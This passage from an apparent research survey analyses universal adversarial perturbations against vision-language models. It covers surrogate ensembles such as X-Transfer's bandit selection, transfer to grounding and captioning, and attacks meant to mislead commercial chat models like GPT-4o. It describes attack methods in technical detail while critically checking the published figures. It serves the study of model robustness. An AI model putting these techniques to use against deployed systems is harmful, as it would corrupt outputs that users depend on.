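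The white-box figures in this ablation are unreliable. The full method scores 99.05% on its own surrogate in the ablation but 90.55% in the main results. Ordinary momentum scores 35.71% on the surrogate, about what the word achieves alone, but 71.86% on CLIP ResNet50. A perturbation that has no effect on the model it was made on is unlikely to transfer that well, so one of these last two figures is probably wrong.

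### Each change by itself

The same ablation tests the image perturbation and the word separately. The last column of the following table is a calculation, not a measurement. It gives the rate one would expect if the two changes acted independently, each breaking its usual share of the pairs regardless of what the other did. All the figures are for text retrieval on Flickr30K, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate:

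| Victim model | Image only | Word only | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet50 | 67.43% | 40.49% | 76.63% | 80.6% |
| CLIP ResNet101 | 65.52% | 41.63% | 77.39% | 79.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 28.34% | 41.47% | 54.97% | 58.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 36.81% | 32.02% | 61.84% | 57.0% |
| ALBEF | 20.33% | 22.73% | 40.98% | 38.4% |
| TCL | 24.34% | 35.30% | 52.37% | 51.0% |

The word alone does more damage than the image perturbation on ALBEF, TCL and CLIP ViT-B/32. The difference is much larger on the fusion models, ALBEF and TCL, for image retrieval, where the word changes the user's query. There, the word has a success rate of 69.12% on TCL and 57.95% on ALBEF, compared with 24.38% and 21.23% for the image perturbation. Image perturbations do more damage only on the two ResNet versions of CLIP. A high success rate for a combined attack on ALBEF or TCL is therefore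 weak evidence that the image perturbation transfers.

These results also make the inference about C-PGC more plausible. HRA's word alone scores 36.32% on CLIP ViT-B/16 and 40.49% on CLIP ResNet50, close to the 37.32% and 40.17% that C-PGC's squared-distance variant reaches on its two CLIP models. The words and surrogates differ, so the agreement may be partly luck. On ALBEF and TCL, HRA's word is far more damaging than that variant.

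The combined rates average 60.7%, close to the 60.8% expected if the two attacks were independent. Fang and colleagues say their own attack benefits from a synergy between image and text, but acknowledge that they optimise the two perturbations separately. HRA also optimises them separately, and there is little sign of synergy in its figures. There could still be a small synergy, because some pairs are easy to break with either attack, which should push the combined rate below the one expected from independent attacks. Optimising image and word together might do better.

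Captioning allows a cleaner comparison of the image perturbations because the attacker has no text to change. In the HRA experiments, ETU lowered BLIP's captioning scores slightly more than C-PGC did, with either CLIP or ALBEF as the surrogate. C-PGC's lead over ETU in retrieval may therefore come more from its adversarial word than from its generator. ETU's developers ran this comparison, so it would be worth repeating independently.

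It is less clear how much of the word's effect is adversarial. Replacing the most important word instead of a random one raised HRA's ASR for image retrieval from 62.57% to 76.95% on TCL and from 57.65% to 70.28% on ALBEF, with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The inserted word has the same purpose in both versions, so the extra 13 or 14 points come from removing a more important word. HRA's developers concede that readers can notice the inserted word. A useful control would put a harmless word in the same place and measure how many retrievals still fail.

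## Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

A perturbation made on one model usually does far less damage to others. The losses and augmentations described so far reduce this difference but do not eliminate it. Computing the perturbation on many surrogate models at once has worked better, at least among CLIP encoders.

### What surrogate and victim must share

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixel values and $g_v$ the victim's, with a higher loss meaning more damage. A sign step on the surrogate changes every colour value by $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small, the victim's loss changes by about

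$$\Delta L_v\approx\epsilon\sum_j \operatorname{sign}(g_{s,j})\,g_{v,j}.$$

A colour value adds to the damage if the surrogate's and victim's gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts from it otherwise. For example, if an image has three values, the surrogate gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the victim gradient is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2), the signs agree on the first two values. The sum is then 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2, a third of the 0.6 that full agreement would give. The damage therefore depends on how well the gradients agree and how steep the victim's loss is.

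*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) applies this first-order argument to VLP models and measures the cosine between the gradients of a CLIP surrogate and those of several targets. It argues that a step with a large surrogate-specific component can work on the surrogate but be unreliable on models that are built differently. Gradient agreement can't fully explain transfer, because the cosine stays the same when surrogate and victim swap roles, while transfer rates often change a lot. Differences in the steepness of each model's loss may explain some of that change. The first-order approximation also holds only for a small step, and the gradients change direction as the perturbation grows.

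Huang and colleagues name architecture, training objective and training data as factors that can affect transfer. These might matter because the architecture determines how a model combines pixels, the objective determines which differences between images the embedding must preserve, and the data determine which shapes and textures the model relies on. But perturbations can transfer even when the surrogate and victim don't match in all three. Those made on ImageNet classifiers, which were trained without captions, disrupt CLIP encoders about as well as several made on CLIP itself.

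*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found something similar with an attack that perturbs each image separately and can query the victim. Five ImageNet-trained surrogate models guided the attack on CLIP ViT-L/14, using 1,000 images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly. Adding more surrogates made the attack considerably stronger, even though they were trained differently from CLIP. This is weaker evidence for universal perturbations, because this attack can use the victim's outputs to correct misleading guidance from the surrogates, while a universal attacker has no access to those outputs.

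### Why averaging over surrogates helps

Suppose the gradient of surrogate $i$ for one colour value is $g_i=c+r_i$, where $c$ is common to all the models, including the victim, and $r_i$ is that surrogate's own quirk. The average over $N$ surrogates is

$$\bar g=c+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i .$$

Averaging over $N$ surrogate models keeps what they have in common and partly cancels what is specific to each. If the model-specific parts are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Averaging over a batch of images likewise partly cancels what is specific to single images.

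The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the average only needs to have the same sign as $c$. For example, if $c=1$ and the quirks follow a normal distribution with $\sigma=3$, the average has the right sign 63% of the time with one surrogate, 91% with 16 and 99.6% with 64.

Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because two encoders trained on the same data could well share quirks that the victim lacks. If the quirks of any two surrogates have a correlation of 0.25, the same calculation gives 73% for 16 surrogates and 74% for 64, and the figure never exceeds 75% however many are added. At that point, adding a different kind of model would help more than adding another of the same kind.

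### X-Transfer: a changing selection of encoders

X-Transfer, which Huang and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, puts this idea into practice. The attack minimises the similarity between each altered image and its original, averaged over $k$ encoders:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb E_x\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \operatorname{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),f_i(x)\big).$$

This objective uses no captions or text encoder, so plain ImageNet photographs are enough. The attack computes each similarity within one encoder's embedding space, so the average can include encoders whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions. This would be impossible if the attack averaged the embeddings themselves.

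The surrogates come from pools of 16, 32 or 64 publicly available CLIP encoders. The smallest pool holds four ResNets, four ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design), four ViT-B transformers and four ViT-L transformers. The pool of 32 adds mostly ViT-B and ViT-L models, and the pool of 64 adds larger transformers and other models. Running every encoder on every batch would be slow, so the attack uses only 4, 8 or 16 at each step, depending on the pool.

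To choose them, Huang and colleagues borrow from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each encoder corresponds to a machine, and its payout is the similarity that remains between the altered and the original images. A high value means that the perturbation hasn't fooled this encoder yet. The encoders with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB) take part in the next step:

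$$\text{UCB}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}} .$$

$R_i$ is a moving average of the similarities measured on encoder $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. The square-root term is a bonus for encoders that the attack has rarely selected, whose $R_i$ may be out of date.

Here is one selection with made-up numbers, for a pool of three encoders and $k=1$ after 25 selections:

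| Encoder | Recent similarity $R_i$ | Times selected | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 5 | 1.13 | 1.53 |

B is the hardest to fool, but the attack selects C because it has used C only half as often. It adds the current perturbation to a batch of images, computes C's gradient and changes every colour value in the perturbation by half a brightness level, within the usual cap of 12/255. Suppose the similarity measured on this batch was 0.20. If the moving average weights old and new values equally, C's $R_i$ falls to 0.30. C has now been selected six times out of 26 and scores 1.34, so the attack selects B next because its score is higher, at 1.41.

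Over a full run, the bonus shrinks and difficulty matters more. One pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, in batches of 1,024, takes about 1,250 steps. Each step uses four of the 16 encoders, so each encoder is selected about 310 times on average. The bonus for an average encoder ends at about 0.23.

With the pool of 16 encoders, the attack took 0.3 GPU-days using one encoder per step, 2.3 using four, and 8.0 using all 16. Using one encoder per step gave a success rate comparable to the best achieved with that pool. This fits the averaging argument, since the perturbation carries over from step to step and accumulates the influence of different encoders even if the attack never computes their gradients together.

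### Nine encoders, one common test

The nine victims, none of which is in the pools, are five OpenAI encoders (ResNet50, ResNet101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) and four from other developers, trained with the SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP recipes. Huang and colleagues added the same perturbation to every image of eight classification datasets and measured the relative fall in accuracy. They tested earlier attacks the same way, using published perturbations or the official code, which makes this the best available comparison between methods. They tested C-PGC without its adversarial word, because only the images change.

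The second column of figures is calculated from their results and leaves out the two CIFAR datasets and the traffic signs, for reasons given below. Retrieval is measured by R@1 on MSCOCO.

| Attack and surrogates | Eight datasets | Five datasets | Text retrieval | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, one ImageNet classifier | 40.7% | 25.8% | 33.7% | 24.3% |
| TRM-UAP, one ImageNet classifier | 42.0% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 26.5% |
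| Meta-UAP, three ImageNet classifiers | 50.8% | 31.9% | 42.5% | 34.1% |
| ETU, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.8% | 34.2% | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| C-PGC, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.6% | 39.2% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| X-Transfer's objective, one encoder | 48.4% | 30.8% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 69.2% | 56.1% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 32 | 73.6% | 63.2% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| X-Transfer, pool of 64 | 75.6% | 66.0% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

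The average relative drop in accuracy over eight datasets is 20.8 percentage points larger with a pool of 16 encoders than with one. Doubling the pool to 32 adds 4.4 points, and doubling it again to 64 adds 2.0. The gains shrink partly because some datasets leave little room for a larger drop. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so an encoder that gives every image the same label is still right 10% of the time. If its accuracy was 90% before the attack, that is a relative drop of 89%, and X-Transfer already reaches 86.6% with 16 encoders. Going from 16 encoders to 64 adds at most one point on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs, but about ten points on average on the other five datasets.

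Among the earlier attacks, those designed for CLIP average about the same as Meta-UAP, which was designed for image classifiers. C-PGC's average is less than a point higher than Meta-UAP's, and ETU's is a point lower. The plain loop with one encoder comes close to C-PGC and ETU. In the five-dataset column, C-PGC leads Meta-UAP by seven points. Meta-UAP catches up mainly on the CIFAR datasets, for instance with 79.3% against C-PGC's 63.7% on CIFAR-10.

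C-PGC and ETU may also have had an advantage because their surrogate, OpenAI's ViT-B/16, is one of the nine victims. Huang and colleagues leave this white-box case out of their plots for single encoders but say the averages in their table cover all nine. If C-PGC's average includes this case, and C-PGC succeeded on every image in it, its average over the other eight victims would be about 46% instead of 51.6%. Its small lead over Meta-UAP is therefore unreliable.

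AdvCLIP's best average in this test is 3.1%, but this figure is not comparable with the others because AdvCLIP is a patch designed for systems built on the surrogate's own encoder. Huang and colleagues also do not report how they applied the patch to their images. The figure conflicts with the original AdvCLIP results as well. The patch behind it was made on ViT-B/16, where Zhou and colleagues had measured an average drop of 64.6 points in retrieval. A drop that large on one of nine victims would alone add about seven points to the average. The test may have excluded this encoder or handled the patch differently, or the patch may do less harm without the extra layers that Zhou and colleagues train on top of CLIP.

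More surrogates don't help every attack. When Huang and colleagues used ETU's loss with their pool of 16 surrogates, the average success rate was 48.2%, slightly below the 49.8% that ETU reaches with one. They conclude that a generic objective is essential for scaling, but don't explain why ETU's fails. One possibility is that the KL divergence in ETU's loss has no upper limit, so a few encoders with large values could dominate both the average and the selection, whereas cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Averaging can cancel the quirks of individual surrogates only if they contribute comparable amounts to the loss.

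### The pool matters more than the selection rule

The attack reached 66.9% when it picked its four encoders from the pool of 16 at random, and 69.2% when it picked them with UCB. Another rule based on the same rewards, which picks at random half the time and otherwise takes the encoders with the highest rewards, reached 69.0%. Huang and colleagues call random selection significantly poorer and describe the rewards as the main driver of X-Transfer's success. But random selection accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points that X-Transfer gains over a single encoder, and the bandit rule adds only 2.3. Huang and colleagues give one figure per rule, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

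The switch from ImageNet to MSCOCO described earlier lowered the average by 3.8 points, to 65.4%. Huang and colleagues treat this drop as evidence that the dataset hardly matters, although it is larger than the one they call significant for random selection. The drop may also be due to fewer steps rather than different images. If the attack made a single pass through MSCOCO, as it did through ImageNet, it took at most about 160 steps instead of 1,250. The pattern computed on MSCOCO had no apparent advantage even in retrieval on MSCOCO itself, where it scored 61.9% for text and the one computed on ImageNet scored 63.7%.

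The pool's effect is harder to isolate because the larger pools also use more encoders per step and contain bigger models. The number of encoders per step probably matters little, given how well one per step did in the pool of 16. The bigger models may matter more. In the pool of 64, the UCB rule mostly chose transformers, and its ten most frequently chosen encoders included ViT-H/14 models trained on very large datasets. Such models are harder to fool. The ten encoders' training data also came from several different datasets, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that varied training data helps.

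The pool of 64 is less varied than its size suggests. Ten members are ordinary ViT-L/14 encoders, and three architectures are each included in two versions, labeled as the 31st and 32nd epochs of what appears to be the same training run. These near-duplicates presumably share most of their quirks, so few of those quirks would cancel out. This could be another reason the last doubling brought only two points.

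Although no victim is in the pools, several have close relatives there:

| Victim | Closest relatives among the surrogates | Pools |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPA ViT-H/14 | Smaller CLIPA model, same dataset | All three |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Larger SigLIP model, same dataset | 32 and 64 |
| EVA-CLIP E/14 | Variant of the same model, same dataset | 64 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Four smaller MetaCLIP models, same dataset | 64 |
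| Five OpenAI encoders | Same architectures, other datasets | All three |

Some of the improvement from 16 to 64 surrogates could therefore come from adding models related to particular victims. But these related models can't explain X-Transfer's lead over earlier attacks, because it was ahead on all nine victims, including the five from OpenAI, and no model in the pool was trained on OpenAI's dataset. Separate averages for the OpenAI encoders and the other four would show how much the related models contribute to the improvement.

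All nine victim models are CLIP-type encoders rather than fusion models such as ALBEF. The large VLMs that Huang and colleagues also test contain CLIP-type encoders too.

The reported success rate also grows with the pool under two other limits on the attacker. When the attack penalises a perturbation's Euclidean length, the average over the eight datasets was 74.0%, 82.9% and 89.7% with pools of 16, 32 and 64 surrogates. For patches, it was 49.9%, 55.9% and 96.0%. However, both penalties weaken as the pool grows. The weight of the penalty on large patches is three times as high for 16 surrogates as for 64, and the Euclidean penalty falls by 40% over the same range. Stronger perturbations may therefore account for much of the increase, so the results under the fixed cap of 12/255 are better evidence that adding surrogates helps.

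### Uneven transfer between encoders

Transfer between architectures also depends on the direction. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made on ResNet encoders do poorly against transformers, while those made on transformers can also fool ResNets. The earlier attacks in their comparison show the same pattern. With a CLIP ResNet as the surrogate, C-PGC's best average was 24.3% and ETU's was 25.2%, about half of what each reached with ViT-B/16. Seven of the nine victims are transformers, so these averages would favour transformer surrogates even if each perturbation worked best against models from its own architecture family.

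ETU's pattern from ViT-B/16 did far more damage to CLIP ResNet50 than to ViT-B/32, even though ViT-B/32 is also a transformer. Huang and colleagues regard transformers as generally more robust, which would explain both observations. A pattern strong enough to move a transformer's embeddings would also move a ResNet's, but not the other way round. In the first-order formula, the ResNets would then have the steeper loss.

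Robustness doesn't fully explain transfer. TRM-UAP averaged 42.0% with a pattern from GoogLeNet, which is also convolutional. C-PGC and ETU scored well below that with CLIP ResNets, even though these surrogates share a training objective with the victims and a dataset with five of them. The attacks differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate, but it does show that a surrogate trained more like the victim is not always the better choice.

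Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence from infrared images in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*. They designed a universal patch of black curves on a five-by-five grid, which covers part of a person's body, and adapted four CLIP-type encoders to infrared images by training a small number of added weights. The attacker sees the surrogate's embeddings but not its gradients, so they used an evolutionary search, with 100 generations of 50 candidates, to find patches that move embeddings away from the usual range for people and change which images have neighbouring embeddings. An attack succeeds if the encoder labels a picture of a person as anything else.

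These are the success rates on one dataset, Infrared-COCO. Each row is one patch:

| Surrogate | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.33% (surrogate) | 14.53% | 51.15% | 13.95% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.75% | 61.67% (surrogate) | 11.38% | 15.56% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.43% | 9.94% | 34.33% (surrogate) | 12.34% |
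| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 46.60% | 5.74% | 19.53% | 48.33% (surrogate) |

The published average for the patch made on OpenAI's encoder is 43.49%, but this includes the result on the surrogate. The average over the three unseen encoders is 26.5%. The corresponding average for the patch made on MetaCLIP is 10.6%.

OpenAI's encoder and MetaCLIP have the same architecture, yet transfer is 51% from OpenAI's encoder to MetaCLIP and only 9% in the other direction. The patch made on OpenAI's encoder even fools MetaCLIP more often than MetaCLIP's own patch does. Differences in robustness would predict the reverse, because MetaCLIP was the hardest of the four encoders to attack directly and OpenAI's was the easiest. Weak patches alone don't explain MetaCLIP's poor transfer, since on another dataset, LSOTB-TIR, a patch made on MetaCLIP fooled it on 82.69% of the images but fooled none of the other three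 encoders on more than 10.63%. The hardest encoder to fool was thus a poor surrogate in this experiment, which is evidence against selection rules like X-Transfer's that favor such encoders. However, X-Transfer combines them with other encoders, which may offset quirks that would limit transfer from a single surrogate.

Many of the lower success rates may reflect no real transfer. Nine of the twelve results on unseen encoders are below 20%, while three older patch designs in the same study fooled these encoders on 18% to 34% of the images. The success rate also counts images that the encoder would have misclassified without a patch. Testing a plain black patch of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from covering part of the person.

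The rates also vary with the dataset. A patch made on OpenAI's encoder fooled EVA-CLIP on between 8% and 44% of the images, depending on which of five infrared datasets Hu and colleagues used. They changed the test images along with the training images, so some datasets may be easier to attack. Even so, a single pair of encoders on a single dataset is a poor basis for judging transfer. These rates shouldn't be expected to hold for faint noise on ordinary photographs, because the experiments used infrared pictures, visible patches and adapted encoders.

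### Weighting the surrogates

At each step, X-Transfer either uses an encoder or leaves it out. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, keep a fixed set of image encoders and adjust the weight of each one. Their targeted attack uses a single perturbation that is meant to make commercial chat models describe any image as if it were a picture the attacker has chosen. The perturbation's size is capped at 16/255, which is higher than X-Transfer's cap.

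Lu and colleagues build on earlier attacks that also combined several encoders, but they identify a different obstacle, the randomness of the gradient. Each step draws a random source image, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target, so the gradient's direction can change sharply from one step to the next. They therefore compare the altered image with $m$ crops of the target and average the results. If the crops are independent, this divides the variance due to the target crop by $m$. The same argument supports averaging over surrogates. In practice, one of the crops is always the region that the surrogate attends to most, so the proof, which covers only random crops, doesn't strictly apply to the full method.

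A universal perturbation can't rely on details of any one image. The attack compares small regions of the altered image with regions of the target and gives more weight to those that already match reasonably well. It also learns a starting perturbation from many targets. With this start, 50 steps did at least as well as 300 steps without it, which helps when there are fewer than 20 source images for each target.

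Lu and colleagues report that, on images not used to make the perturbation, their method's success rate exceeded that of the strongest universal competitor by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0, both older commercial models. Because the method changes the crops, the matching of regions and the starting point together, these gains can't be attributed to the weighting of surrogates. They do suggest that an attack with several surrogates still has other sources of noise to average out.

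## Transfer from one task to another, and through fine-tuning

Most of the attacks described so far aim to break the match between images and captions, and researchers usually test them on retrieval. Developers also use the same encoders for captioning, grounding and other tasks, often after fine-tuning them on new data. A perturbation made for retrieval would be a much bigger threat if it also worked against these systems.

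### Why a damaged embedding should harm other tasks

Suppose several applications use the same image encoder $f$, and each passes the encoder's output to a component $h$ of its own, such as a caption writer or a classifier. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the encoder's output by

$$\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x),$$

and every application receives the changed output. None of them has the original image to fall back on, so no later component can restore what the encoder has lost. The attacker doesn't need to know what the applications do.

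How much the perturbation harms each application depends on that application's component. If $\Delta$ is small, the component's output changes by about $J_h\Delta$, where $J_h$ measures how strongly the output responds to each input number. A component that hardly responds to changes in the direction of $\Delta$ keeps working even if others fail. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, one for the kind of scene and one for whether the main object is on the left or right. A perturbation that reverses only the first number ruins a search for beach photographs but doesn't affect a program that just locates the object.

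Real models also differ in other ways. CLIP's retrieval score uses one vector for the whole image, while the fusion layers in a model like ALBEF can use separate vectors for parts of the image, some of which the perturbation may leave intact. Fine-tuning can also change $f$, so that the same $\delta$ produces a different $\Delta$.

### Moving one perturbation between tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by taking the ETU perturbation they had made for retrieval, using CLIP ViT-B/16 and Flickr30K, and adding it unchanged to the images for two other tasks. In visual grounding on RefCOCO+, a dataset of phrases that refer to objects in photographs, ALBEF's accuracy fell from 51.2% to 48.5% on the validation set. On the two test sets, it fell from 56.7% to 51.5% and from 44.8% to 41.7%. In captioning on MSCOCO, BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 131.4 to 114.8, as mentioned earlier.

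ETU's refinements helped on both tasks, but only a little in grounding, where the plain loop had already lowered ALBEF's validation accuracy to 49.6%. Adding the caption term to the image-only loss did not change that accuracy, but in captioning it lowered BLIP's score from 122.3 to 118.1.

These tests change the model, the dataset and the task all at once, so the small effects don't show that the change of task is to blame. The same perturbation also transfers poorly from CLIP to ALBEF in retrieval. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* allows a better comparison because it repeats the experiment with ALBEF as the surrogate. All the perturbations in the following table come from Flickr30K. The grounding figures are ALBEF's accuracy (%) on the RefCOCO+ validation set, and the captioning figures are BLIP's CIDEr scores on MSCOCO:

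| Attack | Grounding, made on CLIP | Grounding, made on ALBEF | Captioning, made on CLIP | Captioning, made on ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.24 | 51.24 | 131.38 | 131.38 |
| AdvCLIP | 50.45 | 48.21 | 127.14 | 121.79 |
| FD-UAP | 49.09 | 46.08 | 119.63 | 113.26 |
| ETU | 48.50 | 45.49 | 114.81 | 109.34 |
| C-PGC | 41.59 | 39.22 | 117.33 | 112.69 |
| HRA | 32.85 | 31.58 | 106.60 | 108.19 |

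FD-UAP is an image-only attack that targets low-level features such as edges and textures. In grounding, C-PGC and HRA also replace a word of the phrase, and HRA's row is for the version that replaces the most important word. This replacement probably accounts for much of their lead. C-PGC beats ETU by about seven points in grounding but loses to it in captioning, where there is no text to change. HRA gains only 1.3 points in grounding when its surrogate is ALBEF instead of CLIP, although the victim is a version of ALBEF. If the image perturbation caused most of the attack's effect, a matching surrogate should help more.

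HRA's lead over ETU in captioning can only come from its image perturbation, and the size of that lead depends on the surrogate model. HRA is eight points ahead when both use CLIP, but only one point ahead when both use ALBEF. With ALBEF, ETU does slightly more damage by the SPICE metric.

HRA's developers conclude that all the methods transfer notably less well to these tasks than within retrieval. They argue that retrieval relies on the overall similarity between image and text, whereas captioning demands fine detail, so the models learn different features and have different weaknesses. The best evidence for a real loss of effectiveness across tasks is the ETU result with ALBEF as both surrogate and victim. This perturbation has an ASR of 83% in text retrieval, but lowers grounding accuracy by only 11% in relative terms.

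Several simpler explanations don't seem to account for this gap. The change of dataset probably isn't the cause, because the same kind of perturbation, also made on Flickr30K, still reaches 83% in retrieval on MSCOCO. The strictness of R@1 doesn't explain the gap either, because Fang and colleagues measured 65.8% for ETU on ALBEF even at R@10. A grounding model sometimes picks the right region by luck, which keeps its accuracy from falling to zero, but this doesn't explain why ETU lowered accuracy by only 5.75 points when HRA lowered it by 19.7, to 31.58%.

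The remaining possible explanations are the way ALBEF produces its answer in grounding and the different weights of its grounding version. A test in the opposite direction suggests that the weights matter. The HRA paper tested perturbations made on ALBEF's grounding version with RefCOCO+ on retrieval with Flickr30K. ETU's ASR for text retrieval on ALBEF was then only 15.95%, against 83.00% when the perturbation came from the retrieval version. Both figures use the same task and metric, so the metric can't explain the drop. However, the training data also changed, and short phrases about single objects may be poor training data for an attack on whole captions.

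FD-UAP reached 30.39% in this test, nearly twice ETU's rate, which would make sense if low-level features change less between versions of a model. This evidence is weak, though, because the table may contain copying errors. Two neighbouring figures for another attack also appear in the ETU paper as results for a different surrogate and dataset.

### Training a new perturbation for each task

Fang and colleagues also report results on several tasks, but with a different design. For grounding, they trained C-PGC on the RefCOCO+ training set, which has 16,992 images, and tested it on the same dataset. These are the accuracies (%) on the validation set:

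| Victim | No attack | Made on ALBEF | Made on TCL | Made on X-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 58.4 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
| TCL | 59.6 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
| X-VLM | 70.8 | 51.8 | 52.7 | 33.1 |

TCL's grounding score fell from 59.6% to 43.6% with ALBEF as the surrogate, which is good evidence that the attack transfers between models. The result also shows that the method can work on grounding, but not that a perturbation trained for retrieval would work there too. Attacking both tasks this way would require training a separate perturbation for each and knowing in advance which task the model will perform.

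The drops are larger than ETU's partly because C-PGC trained on data from the target task and changed a word in each phrase. Without an attack, ALBEF scores 58.4% here and 51.2% in the ETU experiments, so the two groups evidently used different versions of ALBEF or different ways of extracting its answer.

The perturbation made on X-VLM does almost as much damage to ALBEF as ALBEF's own, leaving it at 37.6% rather than 37.1%. In text retrieval on Flickr30K, the X-VLM perturbation had a success rate of 24%, compared with 90% for ALBEF's own. This pattern could come from a changed word that works on any model, or from a lower limit on the score that both attacks have nearly reached. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, a DO-UAP perturbation made on X-VLM left ALBEF at 56.7%, so the details of training and testing must also matter a great deal.

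The captioning results come closer to a test across tasks. With TCL as the surrogate, C-PGC lowered BLIP's CIDEr score on MSCOCO by a third, from 133.3 to 88.9. The score fell to 92.5 with ALBEF as the surrogate and to 62.5 with BLIP itself. C-PGC's losses compare the altered image's embedding with those of texts and of the original image, and don't involve generating captions. When captioning, BLIP receives only the image. Fang and colleagues don't state which images they used to train these perturbations, but they describe a training sample of 30,000 MSCOCO images, so the training and test images probably came from the same dataset.

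When HRA's developers trained C-PGC on Flickr30K instead, with ALBEF as the surrogate, CIDEr fell by 19 points rather than 41. Other differences between the two implementations seem more likely to explain the gap than the change of dataset, because training on Flickr30K gave the stronger attack in Fang and colleagues' own retrieval tests. When they attacked BLIP on MSCOCO with a perturbation made on ALBEF, the ASR for text retrieval was 68.88% after training on Flickr30K and 59.18% after training on MSCOCO.

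For visual entailment, Fang and colleagues again trained the attack on the task's own data, the 29,783 training images of SNLI-VE. The accuracy of ALBEF and TCL fell by nearly 20% on average. They report this result for reference only, because the dataset has many labelling errors. The attack also replaces a word in the sentence, which can change the correct answer, so a model that judges the new sentence correctly may count as fooled.

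### Gradients that pull in different directions

An attacker who knows which tasks to expect could try to optimise one perturbation for all of them. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines why this is difficult for CLIP and two models derived from it. DenseCLIP draws a box around each object it detects, and ZegCLIP assigns every pixel to a category. Researchers call such tasks fine-grained or dense because the answer depends on particular places in the image, whereas CLIP's retrieval compares the whole image with a text.

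The perturbations in this study are not universal. Liu and colleagues compute a new one for each image with PGD, capped at 8/255, and have full access to both models. That ought to be much easier than a universal attack, and yet the damage hardly crosses from one task to the other. These results are for MSCOCO, with a ResNet50 encoder in both models:

| Attack | Detection by DenseCLIP (mean average precision) | Retrieval by CLIP (R@1, %) |
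|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 46.24 |
| PGD on CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| PGD on DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| PGD on both losses together | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Two-stage method | 5.1 | 0.24 |

An attack strong enough to wipe out CLIP's retrieval lowers DenseCLIP's detection score by only about a sixth. Based on the shared-embedding argument, we would expect a much larger drop, because DenseCLIP started out as CLIP. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the added detection layers and the fine-tuning, but it shows how much a derived model can rely on features that the attack leaves usable.

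According to the paper's abstract, perturbations from fine-grained tasks often transfer better. These figures suggest the opposite, because the attack on DenseCLIP reduced CLIP's retrieval score by 9%, while the attack on CLIP reduced DenseCLIP's detection score by about 15%.

Attacking both losses together fails because PGD adds the two gradients and follows the sign of the sum. For example, if CLIP's gradient for a single colour value is +1 and the detector's is −5, the sum is −4, and the value moves in the direction that makes CLIP's task easier. If the detector's gradients are several times larger for most pixels, the joint attack is little more than an attack on the detector, which is roughly what the table shows.

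Liu and colleagues think the detector dominates because detection responds strongly to single pixels and local features, while CLIP compares whole images with texts and so has smoother gradients. They report that the two gradients often point in different directions, but they give no angles or magnitudes. The detector may instead dominate simply because its loss is on a larger scale than the retrieval loss. Scaling both gradients to equal length before adding them would show whether the tasks still conflict without that difference in scale.

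The remedy is to attack the models one after the other. The method first uses 6/255 of the perturbation budget on DenseCLIP, then keeps that perturbation and uses the remaining 2/255 to push CLIP's output away from its original answer. Attacking CLIP first with the same split gives a success rate of only 14.5% on CLIP, because the larger DenseCLIP step then undoes most of the CLIP step. On ZegCLIP, the two-stage method lowers the segmentation score by 74.9% and CLIP's retrieval score by 91.7%.

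The paper gives the method's success rate in detection for DenseCLIP as 78.8% in two places and 89.8% in another, for what appears to be the same setting. The lower figure fits the average of 89.15% over detection and retrieval given in the introduction.

The second stage may succeed more because CLIP is fragile than because the tasks share a direction. A change of 2/255, fitted to one image, is enough to destroy CLIP's retrieval, so the attacker can use the rest of the allowed change against other tasks. A universal attack lacks this advantage, since C-PGC already became much weaker at 4/255. The two-stage method may therefore not work for universal perturbations, though the order of the stages and the scale of the gradients would matter for them too.

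### Attacking the layers that change least

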